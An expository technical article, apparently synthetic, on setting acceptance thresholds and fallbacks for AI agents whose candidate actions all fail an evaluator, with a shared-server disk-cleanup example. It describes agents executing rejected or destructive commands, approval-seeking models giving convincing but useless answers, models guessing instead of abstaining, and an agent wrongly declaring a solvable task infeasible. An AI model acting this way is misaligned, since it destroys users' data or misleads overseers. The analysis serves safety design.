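# Setting acceptance thresholds for AI actions when no candidate passes

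## Background: proposing, scoring and accepting an action

Many AI systems propose several possible actions, score them, and carry out one. An acceptance threshold is the score that a proposed action must exceed before the system may carry it out. When no action exceeds the threshold, the system needs a rule for what to do instead.

A generator, usually a language model, proposes several actions or answers for a task. These candidates form the candidate pool. An evaluator then scores each one. The evaluator may be a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings), a classifier, a suite of software tests or a person. Its scores are meant to reflect the judgment of an overseer, the person or body whose approval the system is supposed to earn, but they can differ from that judgment. Candidates that score above the threshold pass, and the rest fail. If none passes, the system uses its fallback,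 which may be to draw new candidates (resampling), refuse or stop, or hand the decision to a human (escalation).

Suppose a research group shares a server whose disk is nearly full. The administrator, the overseer in this example, asks an agent to free 200 gigabytes. The generator proposes four commands, the evaluator scores each from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.80.

| Candidate | Space freed | Score | The administrator's view after looking into it |
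|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the home directory of an account with no login for 90 days | 310 GB | 0.71 | Unacceptable: it holds the only copy of a colleague's data |
| Empty the shared scratch directory | 240 GB | 0.64 | Unacceptable: running jobs are writing to it |
| Clear the cache of downloaded software packages | 40 GB | 0.52 | Acceptable: a harmless first step |
| Delete the database's transaction logs | 150 GB | 0.38 | Unacceptable: the group needs them to recover from a crash |

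The agent has the scores but not the last column. No command passes, so the agent goes to its fallback.

### Highest score or threshold

Without the threshold, an agent that took the highest-scoring action would delete the home directory. Drawing N candidates and using the one with the highest score is called best-of-N. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes the scores for one prompt as a list R = [r₁, …, r_N] and the choice as argmax R, the position of the largest entry. A non-empty list of numbers always has a largest entry, so best-of-N always yields an action.

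A worked example from Lambert shows how choosing the best completion for each prompt differs from applying a threshold. There are five prompts with four completions each, and the best completion for each prompt scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall instead selects two completions from the third prompt (0.9 and 0.7) and none from the fifth. A threshold of 0.65 would select the same five. Lambert is choosing material for further training, where leaving out a prompt does little harm, but an agent halfway through a task still has to do something when no candidate passes.

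That use in training is called rejection sampling. Lambert traces the name to computational statistics, where one draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and checks whether each draw is permissible. This check can reject every draw. Picking the top completion for each prompt is still called rejection sampling, but it replaces the check with a ranking.

Recent agents also use ranking to choose actions. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of long tasks in a computer terminal. At each turn, the generator drew four or eight candidate actions. A second, more capable model read the whole list and chose the action it judged most likely to make progress, which the agent then executed. Accuracy rose by 5–10% with four or eight candidates per turn, but results with two were much like those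 with one. The algorithm cannot reject the whole list.

In an older form of best-of-N, the system completes the whole task N times and a judge picks the best finished attempt. Bhandari and colleagues point out that this takes N copies of the environment, and that an agent working on a user's own machine has only one. Likewise, in the disk example, nobody can run all four deletions on the live server and keep the best result, so the evaluator has to judge each command before anyone knows its effects.

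Their paper also gives a condition under which selection does not hurt performance. Let V(s) be the expected return if the generator carries on alone from situation s, and Q(s, a) the expected return if it first takes action a. When the only reward is 1 for a solved task, and later rewards count in full, both are probabilities of success. The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The selecting agent does at least as well as the generator alone if the actions it selects have an average advantage of zero or more over the situations it actually reaches.

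The comparison here is with the generator's own average. If the generator alone would succeed 2% of the time and the best candidate would succeed 5% of the time, selecting it has an advantage of 0.03. The condition holds, but the agent still fails 19 times in 20. A threshold instead sets a standard that does not change with the pool, provided that someone has calibrated the scores against something outside the pool.

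Designers who filter candidates must also decide what the agent does when no candidate passes, and some recent agents act anyway. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) describes a control layer for agents that operate a desktop through clicks and keystrokes. When the agent appears to be stuck in a loop, the system draws four more candidates and removes malformed actions, declarations that the task is done, and anything that repeats the loop. If no candidate survives, it executes the original proposal, which the loop detector had flagged. This usually wastes a step on a desktop benchmark, but on the shared server the equivalent rule would delete the home directory after the evaluator had rejected the deletion.

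Lee and Choi are much stricter about ending the run, the one step that the agent cannot undo. The agent may declare a task finished only when all valid candidates agree that it is.

Other designs use a threshold or let a judge reject candidates, but have no way to decline to act. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), a trained judge replaces the agent's first choice only when a confidence threshold is met; otherwise the agent takes its first choice. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), the prompt tells the judge to mark each candidate VERIFIED, FEASIBLE, REJECTED or UNKNOWN and then rank the candidates with the most promising first, so one could still be ranked first even if all four were rejected.

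### Grounding behaviour in an overseer

The threshold stems from an older question about how to base an AI system's behaviour on a person's judgement without first writing down a goal that captures everything the person cares about. The simplest answer is imitation. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. This is appealing because a perfect copycat never does anything its user would not do, which rules out most catastrophes. For example, it would not delete a colleague's home directory if the user would never do so.

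Real copycats are imperfect, and the essay gives an example of how badly they can do. A person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over in nearly the same way as the person. Always failing therefore matches the person in about 5% of trials, and always stacking slowly matches in none, so by many natural measures of similarity the best imitation is to fail every time. The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never demonstrates.

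Christiano's alternative to copying the overseer is the approval-directed agent. For each possible action, it estimates the rating the overseer would give after considering the action at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. This agent would choose slow stacking, because the overseer would rate it highly even without ever having done it. The ratings must reflect how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, the agent drives across, since crossing is very probably the best action. A rating that penalized a collapse far more than a delay could lead it to stop.

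If the highest-rating rule could choose from every possible action, it would hardly need a threshold. Those actions include asking the overseer and doing nothing, and a sensible overseer would rate one of these highest when everything else is bad. But in a pool of four sampled commands, asking is available only if the generator happened to propose it. The threshold and the fallback restore an option that sampling may have left out.

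Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares imitation and approval as ways to train a model. Approval draws on the common maxim that evaluating behaviour is easier than producing it: an administrator may recognise a good clean-up plan that she would not have thought of. But a model that aims for approval has an incentive to produce ideas that sound convincing and turn out to be useless when tried. If the flaw takes a long time to surface, approval will look better than it is. Hubinger also warns against treating inaction as a solution. He is writing about whole research programmes, where "do nothing" is quite safe but unacceptable because it improves nothing. A server agent that always falls back has the same defect, because it leaves the disk full.

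In a hybrid of imitation and approval, a generator proposes actions that a person might plausibly take, and the overseer's evaluation selects among them. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced one version, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Taylor worried about systems that maximise an incomplete objective, such as a trading program that pursues profit regardless of whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer ranks actions from a trusted source, such as a model of human behaviour, by score and picks at random from the top fraction. Drawing ten human-like candidates and using the best roughly approximates picking from the top tenth.

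The generator protects the hybrid by rarely proposing disastrous commands, however highly the evaluator might score them. If a person would issue such a command once in 10,000 attempts, and the generator copies people faithfully, a pool of 16 candidates will contain one at most 16 times in 10,000. The generator also limits the hybrid, because the evaluator can pick slow, successful stacking only if the generator proposes it.

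### No candidate passes, or no candidate is acceptable

A candidate is acceptable if it is good enough by the overseer's considered standard, regardless of its score from the evaluator. Whether it passes depends only on that score, so an acceptable candidate can fail and an unacceptable one can pass.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | The system can use a good candidate | False acceptance, if the system uses it |
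| **Fails** | False rejection | The system rightly discards a bad candidate |

In the disk example no candidate passes, although one of them, the cache clearance, is acceptable. Discarding it is a false rejection, while discarding the other three commands is correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would still reject the cache clearance, which scores 0.52, and would let the agent delete the home directory, a false acceptance. At 0.50 the cache clearance would pass, but so would two unacceptable commands with higher scores, and an agent that used the highest-scoring command would still delete the home directory. Because the evaluator ranks those two commands above the cache clearance, no threshold can accept the cache clearance without accepting them too.

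The system can observe from the scores that no candidate passes, but it can only infer whether any candidate is acceptable, and the remedy depends on the answer. If the pool contains an acceptable candidate, the evaluator or the threshold is at fault, and the administrator could read the same four lines and approve the third. If the pool contains none, either the generator is at fault or the task has no good solution, and a better evaluator would still reject every candidate.

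An agent can also give up on a task that can still be completed. In a phone task from *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, the unaided agent was asked to delete a set of recipes and declared the task infeasible at its second step. With the judge attached, the same agent chose the search button at the third step and completed the task in 21 steps. This is a single episode chosen as an illustration, but it shows that an agent's report that nothing can work is a judgement and may be wrong.

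The opposite mistake is more dangerous: a candidate can pass even though nothing in the pool is acceptable. Because its score is above the threshold, the system has no signal that anything is wrong and does not invoke the fallback.

### How often the whole pool is bad

Pools with no acceptable candidate can be common. If each candidate has probability p of being acceptable to the overseer, independently of the others, the chance that a pool of N contains no acceptable candidate is (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.02 and N = 16, this is 0.98¹⁶, or about 0.72.

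Best-of-N always acts, so even with an evaluator that never errs, it takes an unacceptable action in at least 72% of tasks. Adding a threshold to the same evaluator would prevent all unacceptable actions and trigger the fallback in 72% of tasks. An evaluator that makes mistakes will let some bad candidates through, and the risk grows with the number of candidates.

Enlarging the pool helps slowly when p is this small. The probability that a pool contains no acceptable candidate is 92% with 4 candidates and about 27% with 64, and it doesn't fall below 5% until the pool reaches 149. With p = 0.2, it is less than 3% for a pool of 16.

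The formula also assumes that p is the same for every task, so it understates how often a pool contains nothing acceptable when tasks differ. Suppose the generator has a 0.2 chance per candidate on one task in ten and no chance on the other nine. The average is still 0.02, but a pool of 16 now contains nothing acceptable about 90% of the time, and on nine tasks in ten, drawing more candidates would not help.

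A pool of N candidates may also contain fewer than N different actions. When Lee and Choi's desktop agents were repeating themselves, four fresh candidates were all different in 47.7% of cases and all the same in 8.4%.

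## What "good enough" means for an evaluator

The 0.80 threshold in the disk example makes sense only if a score of 0.80 means something by itself, which it does not with the most common kind of reward model.

### Why an ordinary reward model has no zero point

To train a reward model, developers usually show labellers two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit scores to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item i a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing pᵢ as exp(rᵢ) turns this into

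P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all comparisons. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction.

Suppose a model trained this way scores the cache clearance at 1.2 and the deletion of the transaction logs at −0.8. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the cache clearance 88% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 4.2 but leaves the prediction at 88%. A threshold of 3 would reject both commands before the change and pass both after it. Collecting more comparisons between the two commands could never show which pair of scores is right.

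*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices do not put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. Because a single network scores the answers to every prompt, the constants are unlikely to be random, but the labellers' choices do not determine them, so a score of 3 could be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

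Standard tests of reward models do not show whether a model's scores can support an acceptance threshold. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A model gets a task right if it scores the better response higher. The paper's best model reached 94.1 out of 100, but a model could reach 100 and still offer no basis for a threshold, because the test only checks which response scores higher.

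Some developers choose a zero by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes adding one constant to all of a reward model's scores so that answers written by labellers averaged 0. A positive score then means that an answer beats the average human-written answer across all prompts. That answer may still be worse than what a person would write for the same prompt, because a single constant cannot correct offsets that vary by prompt.

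Others collect absolute labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that a "trusted acceptance threshold" is hard to set because scores reflect only relative preference. It proposes a model that assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, using labels of good, normal or bad to show which part of the scale a response belongs in. For problems with checkable answers, Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers labeled correct or incorrect and output a probability of correctness.

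However, absolute ratings can be coarse. The annotators in Wang and colleagues' dataset rated each response in a pair from 1 to 5 and also said which one they preferred. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. This is a reason to keep the comparisons and find a zero point for them.

### Letting labellers reject every candidate

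In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) take their solution from the economics of consumer choice, where a shopper can always leave without buying. They let labellers reject all the candidates and treat rejection as one more choice, called the outside option.

A labeller sees a prompt x and several candidates. Each candidate i has a utility R̃(x, yᵢ) plus random noise. Rejecting them all has a utility C(x) plus noise, and the labeller picks the option with the highest total. C(x) is the labellers' tolerance for that prompt, meaning how good a response must be before they will accept it. Rho and Lee expect C(x) to be higher for a factual question than for a creative request, where small errors matter less.

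If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that makes the algebra simple), the probability of picking candidate i is exp(R̃ᵢ) / (exp(C) + Σⱼ exp(R̃ⱼ)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(C), and writing R for R̃ − C, gives

P(pick i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)) and P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)).

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), because the outside option now has a score of zero. The model learns R directly, without estimating C(x). This puts all prompts on a common scale, but you can't tell from a low R whether the candidate was weak or the labellers were strict.

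In the disk example, suppose C(x) is 0.7 on the scale where the cache clearance scored 1.2 and the log deletion −0.8. Their R scores are then 0.5 and −1.5, so a labeller who sees both will choose the cache clearance 57% of the time, the log deletion 8% of the time and neither 35% of the time. Adding 5 to both R scores leaves the odds between the two commands unchanged but lowers the predicted rejection rate to 0.4%. Developers who saw labellers reject both commands a third of the time would know that the increased scores were wrong.

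Dividing the first formula by the second and taking logarithms shows that Rᵢ is the log-odds of picking candidate i over rejecting everything. At R = 0, a labeller who sees only that candidate is as likely to reject it as to accept it. Rho and Lee count any candidate with R above zero as acceptable, which is a lenient standard for a command that nobody can undo. If the overseer wants labellers to accept such a candidate 90% of the time, exp(R) / (1 + exp(R)) must be 0.9, so exp(R) = 9 and R = ln 9, or about 2.2. A 99% standard needs an R of about 4.6. Labellers would accept the cache clearance, which has an R of 0.5, 62% of the time. Which percentage to demand depends on how bad a false acceptance would be compared with a false rejection.

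Rho and Lee tested the model with simulated labellers as part of an experiment on sampling. A sentiment classifier gave continuations of film reviews a true score between −1 and 1, and the outside option scored 0. The program then added Gumbel noise to each score and recorded the highest total as the choice. Even a continuation with a true score of 1 would be accepted only 73% of the time if it were the only candidate, so none could have met a 90% standard. The simulated labellers fit the model's assumptions exactly, which real ones may not.

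### Keeping the rejections in the data

Once labellers can reject everything, the data may become lopsided, and engineers often even out lopsided data before training. Rho and Lee warn against this. Let Q be the true share of each choice and H its share after rebalancing. The learned score becomes

R′ = R + log(H(i)/Q(i)) − log(H(0)/Q(0)),

where 0 stands for the outside option.

Suppose labellers see two candidates per prompt, reject both in 60% of tasks and choose each in 20%. Rebalancing the data so that each outcome makes up a third adds log(1.67) − log(0.56), or about 1.1, to every score. This doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, so a test of ranking would not reveal the error. But a candidate with a true R of −1, which labellers would accept 27% of the time, now scores 0.1 and passes a threshold of zero.

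Rho and Lee suggest treating the rejection rate as information about the generator. If labellers reject most pools, the generator needs work. If they almost never reject one, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough, since nearly everything it ranks is acceptable.

The extreme form of rebalancing is to discard the rejections. H(0) is then zero, so its logarithm has no finite value and the zero point is lost. Wang and colleagues did this with the HelpSteer2 data. Their annotators could choose among six degrees of preference or mark "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The team coded that answer as −100 and excluded it. This was reasonable for their purpose, because the answer doesn't indicate which response is better, but it removed the evidence needed to set a threshold.

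Keeping the label would have produced a zero point, but probably not a useful one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a later dataset in the series, and its annotation guidelines reserve the same option for "egregious issues". If both responses could be better but follow the prompt without a critical error, annotators must state a preference. A zero point learned from these labels would separate hopeless responses from the rest. The deletion of the home directory could easily score above it, because the command frees the requested space and its text doesn't show that the data has no other copy.

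### Good enough compared with what

The wording of the reject option matters because "good enough" can refer to different standards. An overseer can compare a candidate with an absolute standard, with what a person would have done, or with doing nothing. Economists face a similar choice when they set the zero of a payoff scale. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several common choices, including taking no action, the average action and, in medicine, standard care.

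We can apply these to the disk example with the absolute standard that nobody loses data or work they need. We also assume that the administrator, working by hand, would have freed 250 GB by moving old project files to backup storage, and that the disk can stay nearly full for a few days without harm.

| Candidate | Absolute standard | No worse than the administrator's own plan | No worse than doing nothing |
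|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the home directory | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Empty the scratch directory | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Clear the package cache | Meets it | Fails: frees 40 GB instead of 250 | Meets it |
| Delete the transaction logs | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An absolute standard has the advantage of staying the same whatever else is happening, but somebody has to write it down, and small changes in wording matter. For example, adding a requirement that the command free 200 GB would rule out every candidate, and the agent would discard a harmless first step.

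Comparing the agent with a person sets a higher standard here, because the administrator had a better plan than any of the four commands. But the standard would be lower if she would have deleted the transaction logs in a hurry, since that deletion would then count as good enough and the agent would repeat her mistake.

Doing nothing becomes a more lenient baseline as the situation gets worse, even though it looks like the safest one. If the disk will fill tonight and stop every job on the server, emptying the scratch directory is better than doing nothing because it ruins only some of those jobs. In a real emergency the administrator might agree, but an agent that wrongly predicts an emergency will also accept the command.

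In Rho and Lee's method, the comparison depends on what labellers think will happen after they reject everything. Labellers who expect a person to take over will compare the candidates with that person's work, while those who expect the agent to stop will compare them with an untouched disk. The model averages these into one C(x). *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025), a theoretical paper on choice data, gives two conditions for excluding an alternative from the outside option. It should be excluded if it is much better or worse than the other alternatives there, or if it is only sometimes available. Both conditions apply on the server, because asking the administrator is much better than letting the disk fill, and she is not there at 3 a.m. The labelling form should therefore list "ask the administrator" and "leave the disk alone" as separate options, each with its own score.

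### Whether labellers behave as the model assumes

In the model, tolerance varies with the prompt but not with the set of candidates shown. Real labellers' tolerance may depend on both. A labeller might accept clearing the cache when the other candidate is deleting a home directory, but reject it as inadequate when the other candidate is a careful plan to archive old files. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) describes a choice model that allows for this. Each option has a fixed value, but the value of choosing nothing depends on all the options offered. The effect on a threshold could be large. If changing the other candidates shifted tolerance by 1 on the R scale, a candidate's acceptance rate would go from 50% to 73% or 27%, depending on the direction of the shift.

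Indirect evidence suggests that how candidates are presented affects labellers' judgement. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models trained on preferences derived from individual ratings performed worse than they wanted, and they suspect that rating and comparing create different expectations. Their annotators also preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Neither result measures a shift in tolerance, but a developer could measure one by showing the same candidate in randomly chosen pools and checking whether labellers reject it more often in some than in others.

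The evidence against another assumption, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is firmer. Under IIA, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show why this is a problem, using the example of guessing a person's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely choices, adding "feline" makes a model that assumes IIA predict a probability of one third for each, even though adding a synonym for "cat" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog".

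They then trained reward models on the choices of simulated annotators, who preferred GPT-4's informative answers to GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70% of the time. With one answer of each kind per question, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The 70% of choices that went to GPT-4 was split three ways, so each of its answers received about 23%, while the GPT-3.5 answer received 30%. A model that assumes IIA therefore scores the less popular kind of answer higher.

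Rho and Lee acknowledge that their model assumes IIA. They call this "a tolerable approximation" for candidates that answer a single prompt, but add that correlated alternatives would need a richer model. Candidates from one generator are often correlated, and near-duplicates distort the zero point as well as the ranking. Suppose labellers accept a command half the time when they see it alone, so that R = 0. If they see four near-identical versions, the formula predicts that they will reject all four only 20% of the time. But someone who dislikes the command will presumably dislike every version, so the true rate should stay near 50%. To match that rate, a model trained on such pools would have to lower each score to −ln 4, or about −1.4, and the system would then discard commands that labellers like well enough. Developers can avoid this by removing duplicates before labelling or by showing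 candidates one at a time, though the second option loses the finer information in comparisons.

Even a perfect model of labellers' choices would describe what they approve of when they choose, which may differ from what the overseer would approve of after reflection. For example, deleting the home directory of an account with no login for 90 days looks sensible from a one-line description, and the reason to object appears only when somebody opens the directory. If 90% of labellers approved the command at a glance, it would get an R of 2.2 and just reach the 90% standard. Collecting more quick judgements would make that score more precise, but no closer to the one the overseer would give after reflection.

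The InstructGPT team at first had labellers mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The labellers' instructions also changed, so a reject option would have meant something different at each stage. The instructions put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the team really cared about.

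A developer can estimate the gap by giving a random sample of candidates to labellers who have time to investigate. If labellers accept 90% at a glance and 60% after investigation, the difference in log-odds is ln 9 − ln 1.5, or about 1.8. Subtracting 1.8 from every score would correct the average but not the individual cases. For example, the cache clearance and the home directory case would lose the same amount, although only one of them looks worse after investigation.

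## Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

How sure an agent should be before it acts depends on the gain from a good action, the loss from a bad one, and the result of using the fallback instead. Let p be the probability that a candidate is acceptable, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it is not. Let F be the value of the fallback, which is negative if falling back does harm. G, L and F share a scale on which 0 means that nobody ends up better or worse off.

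Using the candidate is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so the agent should accept it when

pG − (1 − p)L ≥ F.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) ≥ L + F, and therefore

p ≥ (L + F) / (L + G).

Suppose a good clean-up command on the shared server is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −9. The threshold is then (9 + F) / 10.

| What happens if the agent falls back | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator frees the space herself, a little later | 0.5 | 0.95 |
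| The disk stays nearly full, without harm | 0 | 0.90 |
| A few people have to postpone their work | −0.5 | 0.85 |
| The disk fills and several long jobs fail | −4 | 0.50 |
| The outcome is as bad as a wrong deletion | −9 | 0 |

The right threshold depends on the fallback. If the disk is about to fill, the threshold should be 0.95 at noon, when the administrator is at her desk, but 0.50 at 3 a.m., when she is unreachable, even though the commands and their risks are the same. When several fallbacks are available, F is the value of the best one.

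The formula also shows when to take the least bad candidate. If the best command in a pool has a p of 0.71, its expected value is 0.71 − 0.29 × 9, or −1.9. The agent should run it only if the fallback has an expected value of −1.9 or lower. Best-of-N runs the top command however low its p, which is right only when the fallback is as bad as the worst action.

The same rule works for reward models whose scores are log-odds of acceptance, such as the model with an outside option described earlier. The threshold on that scale is ln((L + F) / (G − F)), which is ln 9, or 2.2, when F = 0 (the 90% standard from the previous section) and 0 when F = −4. The conversion assumes that the share of labellers who would accept a command is a fair estimate of p.

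### Different costs for different candidates

G and L can differ between candidates, so the threshold can too. In the disk example, any single threshold low enough to accept the cache clearance would also accept two destructive commands that scored higher. Using separate values of G and L for each candidate solves this problem. Suppose the scores are probabilities and stopping does no harm. If clearing the cache turns out to be a mistake, people download some packages again, so L might be 0.05. It frees a fifth of the requested space, so G might be 0.2. Its threshold is then 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.20, and it passes with a score of 0.52. For the other three commands, G is at most 1 and L might be 9, so each needs a score of at least 0.90. None passes, because the highest of them scores 0.71.

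If several candidates pass, the agent should use the one with the highest expected value, which may not be the one with the highest p.

Designers can also change L. If the agent takes a snapshot of the home directory before deleting it, a mistake might mean an hour's work instead of the loss of a colleague's data. Cutting L from 9 to 1 lowers the threshold for that command from 0.90 to 0.50.

### Chow's reject option

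The idea comes from pattern recognition, where the engineer C. K. Chow worked out in papers published in 1957 and 1970 when a machine should decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a version that assigns a loss of 0 to a correct label, 1 to a wrong label and c to rejection. The classifier should give a label only if the label's probability of being correct exceeds 1 − c. This is the formula above with G = 0, L = 1 and F = −c. At c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.80.

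With two possible labels, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so rejection is never worthwhile if it costs more than 0.5. A pool of actions has no such minimum, because every candidate may be bad. Later work also lets the cost of rejection vary by case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), so a designer could set different costs for noon and 3 a.m.

Chow's 1970 paper showed how rejections trade off against errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the trade-off curve equals the rejection threshold, which is the largest probability of error that the system tolerates. At an acceptance threshold of 0.80, that probability is 0.20, so raising the threshold just enough to send 100 more cases to the fallback prevents about 20 errors and discards about 80 correct answers. At 0.95, another 100 rejections prevent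 only about 5 errors and discard about 95 correct answers, so preventing each error requires more false rejections as the threshold rises.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Language models face the same decision when they can either answer a question or say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most language model tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

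*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) proposes stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With G = 1, F = 0 and L = t/(1 − t), the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. An earlier version of the paper incorrectly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2.

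The later version mostly replaces the penalty with partial credit for abstaining. An abstention earns t, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. This has the same effect, because adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold.

| Scoring scheme | Good | Bad | Fallback | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
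| Equal reward and penalty | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Partial credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chow's rule with c = 0.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| Penalty of 9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 0.90 |

Developers who train models to abstain often use rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that, if p is the probability of being correct, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. A model that learned this rule perfectly would answer when it was 51% sure, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does no more harm than a correct answer does good.

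Their remedy adds 1 − 2p̂ to the reward for abstaining, where p̂ is the share of the model's attempts at a question that succeed. This raises the reward only when p̂ is below 0.5, so it strengthens the incentives on either side of the old threshold without moving it. In a single training run, the method scored higher than the fixed rewards on the quality of its abstentions for 17 of 31 sets of test questions.

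*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) also sets the threshold without reference to costs. The method samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Training rewards the model for labeling an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten agree with it, and "unsure" otherwise. The method did well on questions outside its training set, but the cutoff of half is arbitrary, and ten samples can agree on a wrong answer.

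### Stating the threshold in the prompt

The simplest way to apply a threshold is to tell the model about it. The *Nature* study tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering.

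Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to penalties for wrong answers. They tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, with penalties between 1 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty barely changed either figure. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time scores 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 per question.

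A model can also respond to the threshold but adjust by the wrong amount. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a decision rule to the abstentions of Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Without any instruction, the model abstained when its calibrated confidence fell below about 39%. When the prompt stated a threshold, one extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold, so raising the threshold by 10 points had the effect of requiring about 15 more points of confidence.

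### Training models to follow a threshold

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) compared training a model to abstain with training a separate component to check its answers, using the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on short factual questions. For a threshold τ, a correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds τ.

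In the reinforcement-learning runs, the prompt gave a threshold τ of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90, and the model learned from its scores when to answer. For the alternative, the team left the model unchanged and trained a selector to predict whether each of 8,000 sampled answers was correct. After calibrating the selector on 500 other questions, they released an answer only if its predicted probability of being correct exceeded τ. They tested everything at 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement-learning runs had not used. The results are averages over both thresholds on 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

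| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Highest-scoring reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 |

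In all three training runs, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated self-estimate and made fewer mistakes. Results for the reinforcement-learning variants varied so much between runs that the team could not tell whether any of its changes helped. The stated threshold also had little effect on these models. Raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a variant whose reward did not depend on τ.

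The threshold is hard to learn partly because this kind of training compares each sampled response with the average of the others for the same question. A correct answer scores 1 more than a wrong one whatever τ is, so if every sample is an answer, changing τ shifts all the scores equally and the comparison cancels the shift. The model can learn about the threshold only from groups in which some samples abstain.

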